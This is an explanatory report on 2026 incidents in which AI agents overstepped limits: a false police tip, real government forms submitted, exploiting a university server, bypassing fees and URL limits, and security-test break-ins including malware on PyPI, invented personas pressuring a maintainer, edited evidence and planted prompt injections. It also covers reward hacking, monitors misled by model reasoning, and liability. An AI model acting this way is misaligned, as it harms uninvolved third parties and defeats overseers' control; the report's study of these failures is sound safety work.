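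If Shambaugh is right, the operator caused the attack mainly by giving the agent a combative personality and then not supervising it. The operator ran MJ Rathbun on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's private data but not Shambaugh. The set-up even seems to satisfy Meta's Rule of Two, since the agent read comments from strangers and could publish, but had no private data to leak. A confirmation step before each blog post would have given the operator a chance to stop the attack, though the operator might have approved the post without reading it.

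If the operator did direct the attack, it was misuse rather than an unsanctioned action. Shambaugh argues that this makes little difference to victims, because personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

### The Philadelphia tip

Late on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Claude wrote that it "may have information regarding this case" and that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. It asked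 the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, sign in or sign up anywhere, give out personal data or make destructive submissions, but it hadn't forbidden sending forms in general. The instructions covered the usual dangers of running a program on random websites, but apparently nobody had considered that a false answer on a form could itself do harm. A person with the same instructions would probably have known not to invent a witness statement. The model may have decided that the tip wasn't destructive, or may not have considered whether it was.

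PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes, from CBS News, Anthropic's interpretation that Claude appeared to be producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. The tip fits this interpretation, since it was vague, it gave the police no way to reply, and Claude had nothing to gain from it. But a detective who received the tip would have had no way of knowing that it might be example content.

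No detective followed up the fake homicide tip, because the police website's filter marked it as spam. FOX 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* says that a person normally reviews every tip. That reviewer might have wasted some time on this one, but could hardly have acted on an anonymous sighting with no details. A false tip that named a real person could have done much more damage, and the police haven't explained why the filter caught this one.

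No investigator read the tip, but the police still took the incident seriously, noting that unsolved cases involve grieving families. They called the delay unacceptable, since Anthropic did not find the tip until 28 September and did not tell them until 7 October. The incident also used public money, because the city's lawyers, technology office and mayor's staff all became involved. It is unclear whether anyone could be criminally liable for a false tip that no person decided to send. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic told the police it had stopped the automated test and added a further check to future ones.

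### Forms that Claude shouldn't have submitted

Anthropic described the tip and a number of other cases on 9 October, in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It sorted them into four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
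- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's tool for fetching pages

Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts, the stored records of what its models did. It began in July with security tests in which the models were supposed to have no internet access, and later added tests that deliberately gave Claude access. It first looked for incidents as serious as the break-ins it had reported that summer. When it found no more, it looked for milder ones. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems, so outsiders can check only the few cases in which the organisation has come forward or the press has identified it.

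In one test, an unreleased research model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that several times, when the copy failed to open or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the government's website and submitted the real form.

The US State Department separately disclosed that an Anthropic test model had submitted 20 applications for nonimmigrant (temporary) visas. The department processed none of them and said nobody had hacked its systems. PJ Media dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts all 20 in 2026 and adds that they were incomplete. If the 2025 date is correct, most of the applications went unnoticed for more than a year. They may be the forms from Anthropic's practice test, but Anthropic did not publicly name the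 agency in that case.

A list of allowed websites would probably have prevented the practice-form case. The model needed only the practice site, so the surrounding program could have blocked every other address. Such a list is easier to write when the developer knows in advance which sites a task needs. It wouldn't have worked for the Philadelphia test, where the purpose was to visit random pages.

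In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to fill in a form and stop before the final confirmation, but it submitted the form several times, according to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Anthropic says this happened because the model expected another screen after it clicked. People make this mistake too, because some websites show a summary before the final step and others submit everything on the first click.

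Any agent that asks for approval before it submits something has to recognise which click submits, and Haiku got this wrong. The surrounding program could instead hold back every POST request until the user approves it. That would be more reliable, but it would interrupt many harmless actions and miss changes that some websites make in response to GET requests.

### Working around a restriction

The other cases involved restrictions or broken tools. In one, a university's online service for scientific calculations kept returning an error when Claude Mythos Preview tried to use it. The model examined the site, found a security flaw and used it to run the calculation on the university's server. Getting a result from a public service is an ordinary research task, but a person who ran commands on someone else's server through a security flaw could be breaking the law in many countries, even if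 they only wanted to finish a calculation.

In another case, Claude needed data for a statistics project and found a way to get it without paying the fee a government agency charged. The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State’s Voter Data* reported that Anthropic confirmed to Axios, shortly before the US midterm elections of 3 November, that Claude had obtained Georgia's aggregate vote counts this way. The headline makes the incident sound worse than it was, as Anthropic said Claude hadn't touched the voter registration system, changed any voting records or retrieved records of individual voters. Georgia's deputy secretary of state, Jordan Fuchs, also said the information was publicly accessible, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude Bypassed a Paywall to Access US Election Data*. Georgia seems to have lost a fee, and its officials had to answer questions about election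 security a few days before an election.

Anthropic also asked Claude Mythos 5 to work out where a photograph had been taken. The model tried to narrow down the location with a local government's property map, but it had limited ability to click through web pages, so it found a way to get the map data directly from the server.

Some models used free link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of the web addresses their tool would open. Nobody outside Anthropic is known to have been harmed by this, but a model that gets around such a limit to finish a harmless task may weaken the protection against hostile pages that try to steal data through the addresses an agent opens.

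Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning that Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*).

Persistence is useful in an agent when, for example, a restaurant's booking page doesn't load and the user would want it to try again or look for another page. But the agent has to recognise when the alternative is something the user or the website's owner wouldn't allow. Some barriers, such as a fee, make this clear. In the university case, the barrier was an error rather than a restriction, and it would have been fine for Claude to look for another calculator, but not to break into this one. In the practice-form case, nothing stopped the model from opening the government's website, so it had to understand from the word "practice"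 that it shouldn't use the real form.

### How could training reward persistence?

Anthropic connects persistence with reward hacking. According to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, the company thinks flaws in its training environments may have taught the models that finding loopholes and avoiding restrictions would be rewarded. A training environment consists of a set of tasks, the tools a model can use, and a program that scores the result.

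Suppose the scoring program gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and that in some tasks the intended tool is broken. A model that stops and reports the problem gets 0. If a workaround succeeds one time in ten, a model that tries it gets 0.1 on average. Over many tasks, the model learns to try workarounds, even though nobody intended to teach it that.

The developer could deduct a point each time it catches a workaround. If the workaround succeeds with probability *p* and the developer catches it with probability *d*, its average score is:

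*p* − *d*

Stopping is then the better choice only if *d* is greater than *p*. If a weak model's workarounds succeed 10% of the time, the developer needs to catch more than 10% of them. If a stronger model's workarounds succeed 60% of the time, the developer needs to catch more than 60%. These numbers are invented, and real training is more complicated, but a scoring system that worked for one model could fail for a better one for this reason. A developer could also give points for stopping and explaining the problem, but would have to make sure the model didn't learn to give up on tasks it could have done properly.

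Anthropic had made a related point in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Security evaluations, in which the model is supposed to look for ways into a system, create pressure towards persistence and creative ways of working around obstacles, it wrote. These evaluations make it plausible that a model could learn the same habit elsewhere, but they aren't direct evidence about training on ordinary tasks.

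Anthropic's explanation is also still a hypothesis. The company warns that a model's account of its own actions isn't a reliable guide to its motives. A better test would be to train one copy of a model in the flawed environments and another in repaired ones, then give both the same broken tools. If the second copy stopped and asked for help much more often than the first, Anthropic would have good evidence for its explanation.

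The explanation partly supports Oliver Habryka's 2022 objection to rewarding models for what they do online. But Anthropic blames flaws in the training environments, and a model could learn to get around restrictions just as well on an imitation website. The explanation is therefore a stronger argument against careless rewards than against training on the live web.

Anthropic is changing its training and has built tools that detect and block such behaviour. According to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию*, the tools stopped all the described cases in Anthropic's tests. Stopping them is a minimum requirement, since the developers knew about those cases when they built the tools. Anthropic also plans to move its internal agents onto central, isolated infrastructure. It acknowledges that its training in good behaviour isn't yet enough for agents that search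 the web and use computers.

### OpenAI's cases

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has had this problem. In September 2026 it disclosed six reports of what it called "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in its models, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI's known cases also include two from Australia, one involving an agent on the portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the other bushfire data from New South Wales.

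The harm depends on whether an agent read something private, changed something or slowed down a service that people needed. It is hard to judge from the subjects alone, though both are sensitive. A health portal has public pages as well as private records, and information about fires is often meant for everyone.

OpenAI has also sent notices to more than 100 organisations, but a notice doesn't necessarily mean there was a breach. A careful company may notify an organisation whenever an agent contacted its website in a way nobody intended, even if the website refused the request. The number of notices is therefore a poor basis for comparing developers' agents, because a developer that sends more may be more careful about disclosure.

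### What caused these acts, and what harm did they do?

| Case | Most likely cause | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun's blog post | Gap in instructions, with little supervision | Public attack on a named person |
| Philadelphia tip | Gap in instructions | False tip that no investigator read; staff time |
| Form submitted before the final confirmation | Misread page | Unwanted submissions |
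| Real government form used instead of a practice copy | Persistence | Unwanted submissions |
| Calculation on the university's server | Persistence | Unauthorised use of a server |
| Georgia vote counts | Persistence | Unpaid fee; staff time |
| Property map | Persistence | Data obtained despite a restriction |
| Link shorteners | Persistence | None known outside Anthropic |

Some of these causes are uncertain. MJ Rathbun's attack belongs in the table only if the agent acted alone. The Philadelphia tip could also count as a misread page, if Claude thought a working police form was part of an exercise. But it doesn't look like persistence, because no restriction or broken tool blocked Claude.

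The causes need different remedies. A developer can close a known gap by adding another rule, but can't foresee every form on the web. Forbidding all submissions unless the task requires one would be safer, and would have prevented the Philadelphia tip. For misread pages, having software outside the model control the final click helps. Persistence is the hardest to prevent with instructions, because the model is already getting around a restriction. A firm limit in the surrounding program works better, though the link shorteners show that a model may find a way past that too.

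Taking away write access would have stopped the false tip, the visa applications and the attack on Shambaugh. It might not have stopped Claude from getting the vote counts or the map data, since both tasks were to read something. An agent with read-only access can still break a website's rules about who may read what.

The harm fell almost entirely on third parties, none of whom had agreed to take part in an experiment. The operators got their calculation, their statistics or their blog post, while a volunteer, a police department, a university and several government agencies dealt with the consequences. No one is known to have lost money beyond an unpaid fee, and no public record is known to have changed, but this may be partly because Anthropic gives little detail about most of its cases.

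People also send false tips and get around paywalls, and the police website had a spam filter before Claude visited it, so the agents add less risk than the full list suggests. The agents' actions were different because nobody had decided to do them. A person who invents a witness statement usually has a reason and knows it is wrong, but an automated test can produce one by accident every time it runs.

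### Why is there no rate per task?

Developers have not published enough to calculate how often an agent does something like this, such as whether it happens once in 1,000 tasks or once in a million. The largest number available comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In September the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

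Dividing the number of incidents by the number of transcripts does not give a rate per task. The 20 visa applications come to one per 24 million transcripts scanned, or one per 460,000 reviewed, so the choice of denominator changes the result by a factor of about 50. The transcripts include training runs and the logs of subagents, which are agents that do part of a larger job for another agent, so one task can produce many transcripts. Many of the tasks had nothing to do with the web, and a transcript can contain a web address that the model never opened.

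The number of incidents is just as uncertain. Anthropic gives examples but often says only that something happened "several times". The September scan looked for break-ins at least as serious as those Anthropic already knew about, so it could have missed a false tip or an unpaid fee. An earlier scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts from security tests overlooked a set of transcripts that included a fourth break-in.

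Even a correct count of misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests wouldn't give the rate for ordinary users. Tests may use unreleased models, strange tasks and random websites, which probably makes misbehaviour more common than in everyday tasks such as booking a table. But a customer's agent may work in logged-in accounts, where the same mistake would do more harm. The most informative measure of persistence would be the share of blocked tasks in which the agent gets around the restriction instead of stopping. A developer could measure this on imitation websites by deliberately breaking the tools.

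### Minor mistakes or an early warning?

Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the break-ins during its security tests. The known facts support this. The State Department processed none of the visa applications, the murder tip went to a spam folder, and the Georgia data was public. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but the police and the State Department independently confirmed the important facts about their own cases.

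The White House's AI task force used harsher language, describing the incidents as unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems, according to HuffPost Greece. "Fraudulent" fits the content of a made-up tip, but it usually implies intent to deceive, and there is little evidence of that.

Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* quotes Anthropic as saying that it doesn't want to play down its findings, because the same behaviour could do far more damage as models become more powerful. Mint reports that an expert interviewed by Reuters suspects leading AI companies have had other incidents that they haven't detected or disclosed. This is only a suspicion, but the known cases come mainly from a company that went looking for them.

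The cases suggest that as models improve, careless mistakes may become rarer while persistence becomes more dangerous, unless training also teaches models when to stop. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, invented the tip and misjudged which click would submit a form. A more capable model might better understand what a police form is for and how a website works. Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, found and used a security flaw that a weaker one would probably have missed.

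Anthropic's changes to its training, safeguards and evaluations partly support Jacob Hilton's view that developers would learn from early failures. The changes will have worked if its next models behave better when a page doesn't load or a website requires payment. To show this, Anthropic would have to publish the same measurements for its old and new models, including the cases in which they stopped and asked for help.

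## What do the 2026 break-ins during security tests show?

The break-ins that Anthropic considers much more serious than its false tip and unwanted forms happened during hacking tests, which measure how well a model can attack computers. Developers often use a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent receives a made-up story and a practice target and must find a hidden piece of data called the flag. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop the public product from helping with hacking, because otherwise the test would partly measure the filters. In 2026, agents from more than one company went beyond the practice target and attacked real people and organisations.

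In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test got out of a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own records.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, from January, and in September it published an assessment of what its models had done. One outside partner had built all the exercises. The prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The prompts also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. In each of the seven runs, a single copy of Claude worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

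- Claude Mythos 5 (one run) published malicious software on PyPI, the public site where most Python users get their software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that deliberately install new software in isolation to check it. PyPI removed the software within an hour.
- Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted an account.
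- An unreleased research model (one run) lost its practice target when the exercise shut it down on a timer. It then went after neighbouring systems that belonged to unrelated organisations, got into one, recognised a real company's name and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run) accidentally cut itself off from its practice target. It tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. During the run it also took control of a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.

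Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected. It also found that Claude never hid evidence of its actions, coordinated with other agents or pursued any goal except the flag. The Opus 4.6 incident worries the company least, largely because the model kept trying to stop.

### Did Claude think it was in a simulation?

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude kept calling the internet a simulation in its written reasoning, so the company concluded that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now names two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency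 to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

The strongest evidence for biased reasoning is that Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system but rarely did so in the middle of the task. When fresh copies of the model were shown the results it had seen during the incident, one at a time, they judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so only about 1% of the time.

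Anthropic also replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan. When the researchers added evidence that the internet was real, the model said it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without that evidence. This suggests that a mistaken belief was not the main cause, since correcting it should then have prevented many of the attacks.

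Mythos 5's behavior depended partly on whether it believed it was on the real internet. When Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that the system was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the software by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. It seems to have needed near certainty that the system was real before it would stop, whereas a careful person would stop once they seriously doubted that it was a simulation.

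Reminders also lost much of their effect within a few steps. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if a reminder of the task's limits came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier. The original run had more than 1,800 steps. An operator who states a rule once, at the start of a long task, may therefore get much less protection than a short test would suggest.

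The other two models that Anthropic studied closely behaved differently. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. In replays, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. The rate fell to 23% when the site displayed a notice forbidding access, and most of the remaining activity was reading. A firm instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero, so clearer instructions might well have prevented this incident.

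The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was not. It stopped when it recognised a real company, but this may have been luck, because in replays from that point it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. When Anthropic instead told the model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it always did so within four steps of losing its target. It is easy to give an agent an acceptable way to end a task it cannot complete, but the Opus 4.6 case shows that the agent must also be able to use it.

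Nobody has established whether Mythos 5 knew it was doing harm. Anthropic used tools meant to interpret a model's internal activity and found weak evidence that Mythos 5 sometimes had doubts it didn't express. The company considers these results inconclusive, and its researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

### The UK institute's test

Anthropic's models had been told something false about the internet, so their behaviour could still have a more innocent explanation. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, saw similar behaviour in a test where it had deliberately provided internet access so that the agents could download tools and work under the conditions a skilled human attacker would have.

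AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, about 8%, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

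Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. These rates are less reliable than rates from the same number of independent runs would be. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI tools to run malicious code, and it planted hidden instructions for other AI systems, a prompt injection attack carried out by an AI agent. Anthropic's reassurance that Claude never hid evidence or coordinated with other agents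 applies to its own four incidents, not to this test.

AISI found no resulting harm, though some actions had limited effects outside the test. It gives much of the credit to people's caution. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic only on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and then stopped every run within an hour.

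The institute accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. But some agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly.

The agent's written reasoning shows both of Anthropic's faults. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent wrote, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." But it still seems to have concluded that the developers on GitHub were characters in the exercise.

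In October AISI and Anthropic each published a closer analysis. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the original run from one point, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack 83% of the time and three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time.

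AISI also edited the summary of earlier events that Mythos 5 was working from, to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate didn't fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement stopped the PyPI attack. The position of the warning may explain the difference, because Anthropic put its statement immediately before the decision, and its other experiment showed that reminders quickly lose their effect.

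### Other companies, and the case for isolation

On the day AISI published its report, a second testing organisation disclosed more cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had tried to break into outside systems, sometimes successfully, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Kumari describes an incident involving Meta's Muse Spark as similar to the Hugging Face one. The Indian Express also lists Google and China's Moonshot AI among companies that have disclosed rogue or undesired behaviour by agents. That category is much broader than break-ins, so the list is weak evidence of how many companies' models have attacked anyone.

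The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* argues that the fault lies mainly with the companies that supply the tests, since breaches at three AI developers trace back to one vendor. This helps explain how the models reached the internet, but not why Mythos 5 invented people to deceive a software maintainer in AISI's test.

Anthropic believes its own incidents wouldn't have happened if its partner had isolated the exercises as intended. That supports the 2022 argument for keeping models offline, at least during dangerous tests. The Hugging Face incident supports it only partly, since OpenAI had tried to keep those agents off the internet.

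### Do newer models behave better?

Anthropic built three simulated tests to compare its models. The first is a hacking exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted targets. A model fails if it does something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The second gives the agent ordinary programming and data work that it can't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The third is a simplified version of part of the Hugging Face attack. None of the models in the table below carried out that attack, but a copy of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs.

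| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox during ordinary technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise. But they did no better than Opus 4.6, an older model, so the results look more like one unusually bad model than steady progress. The test of ordinary technical work shows clearer improvement. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to leave its sandbox, although Anthropic's own figures show that Sonnet 4.6 tried more often.

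The absolute rates are probably higher than in real use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often real users give agents impossible tasks. Whenever a model did something severely harmful in the hacking exercise, it had also correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. Järviniemi and colleagues think evaluators should still treat such behaviour as important evidence, since Mythos 5 gave the same justification when its targets were real.

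Anthropic hasn't identified a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it has found that its choice between two versions of the model probably contributed. One version practised on tasks with a genuine obstacle, where it scored well only if it accepted failure and left the obstacle alone. The other had no such practice and was also penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it as Mythos 5 even though it did slightly worse in safety tests.

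The company now says leaving out the practice tasks was a mistake. It later trained a copy of the model with more of them, and the copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released model averaged 4.1. The developer had traded caution for convenience, and the people who preferred the more convenient model could not easily see what they were giving up.

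### Do the break-ins say anything about everyday use?

In a hacking exercise, the agent is supposed to attack computers, and its mistake is to attack the wrong ones. Ordinary tasks, such as booking a hotel, don't involve attacking computers, so Anthropic thinks these incidents are unlikely to recur in ordinary use. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Mythos 5, the model that behaved worst, is also available only to selected organisations, so most people will never use it.

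But the incidents were more than ordinary hacking aimed at the wrong target, because biased reasoning and recklessness can also occur in other tasks. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both elsewhere. In a business test, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices, a practice it had previously called unethical. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that used a security flaw to finish a university calculation, had also searched a computer for users' login details when it shouldn't have.

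The closest parallels to everyday errands come from training, where models practise on imitation websites. In one ticket-buying task, Mythos 5 had no card of its own, so it used a colleague's, reasoning that this was acceptable in a sandbox. On other tasks, models guessed passwords or put invented financial details on application forms. Anthropic found reckless, dishonest or destructive acts with similar excuses in about 1 in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes. They were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution.

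The model was right that those websites were fake, but Anthropic suspects that models trained mostly on imitations may come to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Training agents on copies of the web prevents direct harm to real websites during training, but it could also teach a model that its actions on a website have no consequences. Developers may therefore need to reward careful behaviour on the copies too.

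A later Anthropic test, called Siren, is closer to everyday work. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes how Anthropic gave six models ordinary maintenance tasks in sandboxes with an easily found flaw. The models couldn't finish some of the tasks without leaving the sandbox, and there were login details or files outside it. Mythos 5 misused what it found in 25.8% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the four newer models in 0.6% to 1.6%.

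The newest models' results are encouraging, especially since Anthropic had switched off the safeguards of its public products. But in 43% to 67% of scenarios, their output mentioned that they might be in a test. This happened more often than with the two older models, and the researchers don't know whether it made the newest models more careful. Mythos 5.1's result is another reason for caution, because the model had never tried to leave its sandbox in the earlier test of programming and data work. A good result on ordinary tasks may therefore not predict the next result.

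Models left the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when Anthropic described it to them and told them to stop and report if a task required access they didn't have. With these instructions, the newest models left it in about 2% of cases or fewer, but Mythos 5 still left it in almost a quarter.

### Would the usual safeguards have stopped the break-ins?

Anthropic ran several safeguards on the transcripts of the three incidents it had studied closely. The hacking filters in its public models would have blocked all three almost immediately, because the prompts described a hacking exercise. This is weak evidence about how the filters would handle an agent that goes wrong while booking a hotel, since nothing in the user's request would trigger them. When Anthropic tested the filters on the models' actions alone, they flagged more than 40% of the steps in each transcript, and a single flag is enough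 to end a session. The filters would probably stop a serious attack even if it began with an innocent request, but they aren't designed to catch a false statement on a form.

Auto mode is more relevant to ordinary users because it isn't limited to hacking. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, which Anthropic thinks would have been enough to stop both. It would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions, possibly because that run looked like a normal exercise. Mythos 5 often tried something similar after a block, though Anthropic saw only simple changes of approach.

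A third safeguard, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the safeguard flagged about 50%. A human supervisor who reads an agent's explanation before approving an action could be misled in the same way, so it would be safer to check the proposed action and its target first.

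Anthropic says its newest monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour. However, it built them after the incidents, so their reliability on cases their designers haven't seen is still unproven.

Most of the evidence about these safeguards comes from Anthropic. METR is investigating the four incidents independently, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that METR's 5 November report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research was separate from this investigation. METR had not yet published findings on the incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from before and after the incidents and allows employees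 to share confidential information, so METR should be able to check whether Anthropic explained these four cases correctly and whether it missed others.

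## Who is legally answerable for what an agent does online?

Many offences depend on what a person knew or intended. Reporting a false sighting to the police, for example, may be a crime if the witness invented it, but not if they honestly mistook one man for another. An AI agent can send an invented sighting without anyone having decided to send it. The law doesn't treat the agent as a person, so a prosecutor has to show that a human or a company had the required knowledge or intent, which is hard in several of the 2026 incidents. Claims for compensation and action by regulators often don't require intent, so they are more likely to succeed.

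### Did anyone knowingly send the Philadelphia tip?

Pennsylvania's statute on false reports to the police, 18 Pa.C.S. § 4906, makes it an offence to:

- knowingly give an officer false information with intent to implicate someone else
- report a crime or other incident, knowing that it did not occur
- pretend to have information about a crime, knowing that one has none

Claude's tip named no suspect, and the murder was real, so only the last offence fits. It is a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in prison.

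A prosecutor couldn't charge Claude, because Pennsylvania's criminal code applies only to people and, where relevant, to corporations and associations. The code does apply to the employees who ran the test, but Anthropic says it discovered the tip more than two months after Claude sent it. The employees may have been careless in letting a model fill in forms on random websites, but carelessness isn't enough for an offense that requires knowledge. Someone who gets an innocent go-between, such as a child, to deliver a false report is as guilty as if they had delivered it themselves. A court would probably treat a person who told an agent to invent a tip the same way, but only if that person knew the tip was false.

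Anthropic could in principle commit the offence as a company, but for crimes like this one, Pennsylvania generally requires that the board or a senior manager authorised, carried out or recklessly tolerated it. Nothing public suggests that a senior manager knew the test was sending false information. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if it happened again, because Anthropic now knows that its models can send false information.

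On the known facts, probably nobody committed this offence. Hindustan Times reported that the police found no evidence of a break-in. The police said technology companies must take "all appropriate steps necessary" to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. This is a demand for reasonable care, the standard in negligence law.

### Liability without intent

An injured third party could sue the agent's operator, a company that deploys the agent to serve its customers, or the developer of the model. One company can have more than one of these roles. In Philadelphia, Anthropic was both operator and developer.

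A person suing for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care, breached that duty and so caused the harm. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun would have trouble arguing that they took reasonable care, because they told it to answer comments by itself and say they didn't read its attack on Scott Shambaugh before it appeared. But US courts generally don't award negligence damages for financial loss alone, without injury or property damage. This would rule out many claims, since the losses agents have caused so far have mostly been staff time and unpaid fees.

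Agency law fits AI agents badly. An employer is usually liable for what an employee does wrong at work, even if the employer was careful. However, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, says that only a person can be an agent in this sense and treats computer programs as instruments of their users. A victim therefore can't simply rely on the rule for employers, and a user can't blame the program as they might blame an employee who disobeyed them. Since January 2026, California has also barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm.

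A developer may also be liable for a defective product, in many states even if it took reasonable care. It is unclear whether courts will treat a language model as a product and what they would count as a defect in a program that usually does the right thing. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, described the theories in recent suits over consumer AI as "untested". Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* gives the claimants' view that conduct which would be illegal for a person shouldn't be immune because software was involved. In 2024 the group brought the first wrongful-death case against a chatbot company, Character.AI, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed product liability claims to proceed. That case concerned a chatbot's conversations with a teenager, so it is only a rough guide to how courts would treat an agent that damages a stranger's website.

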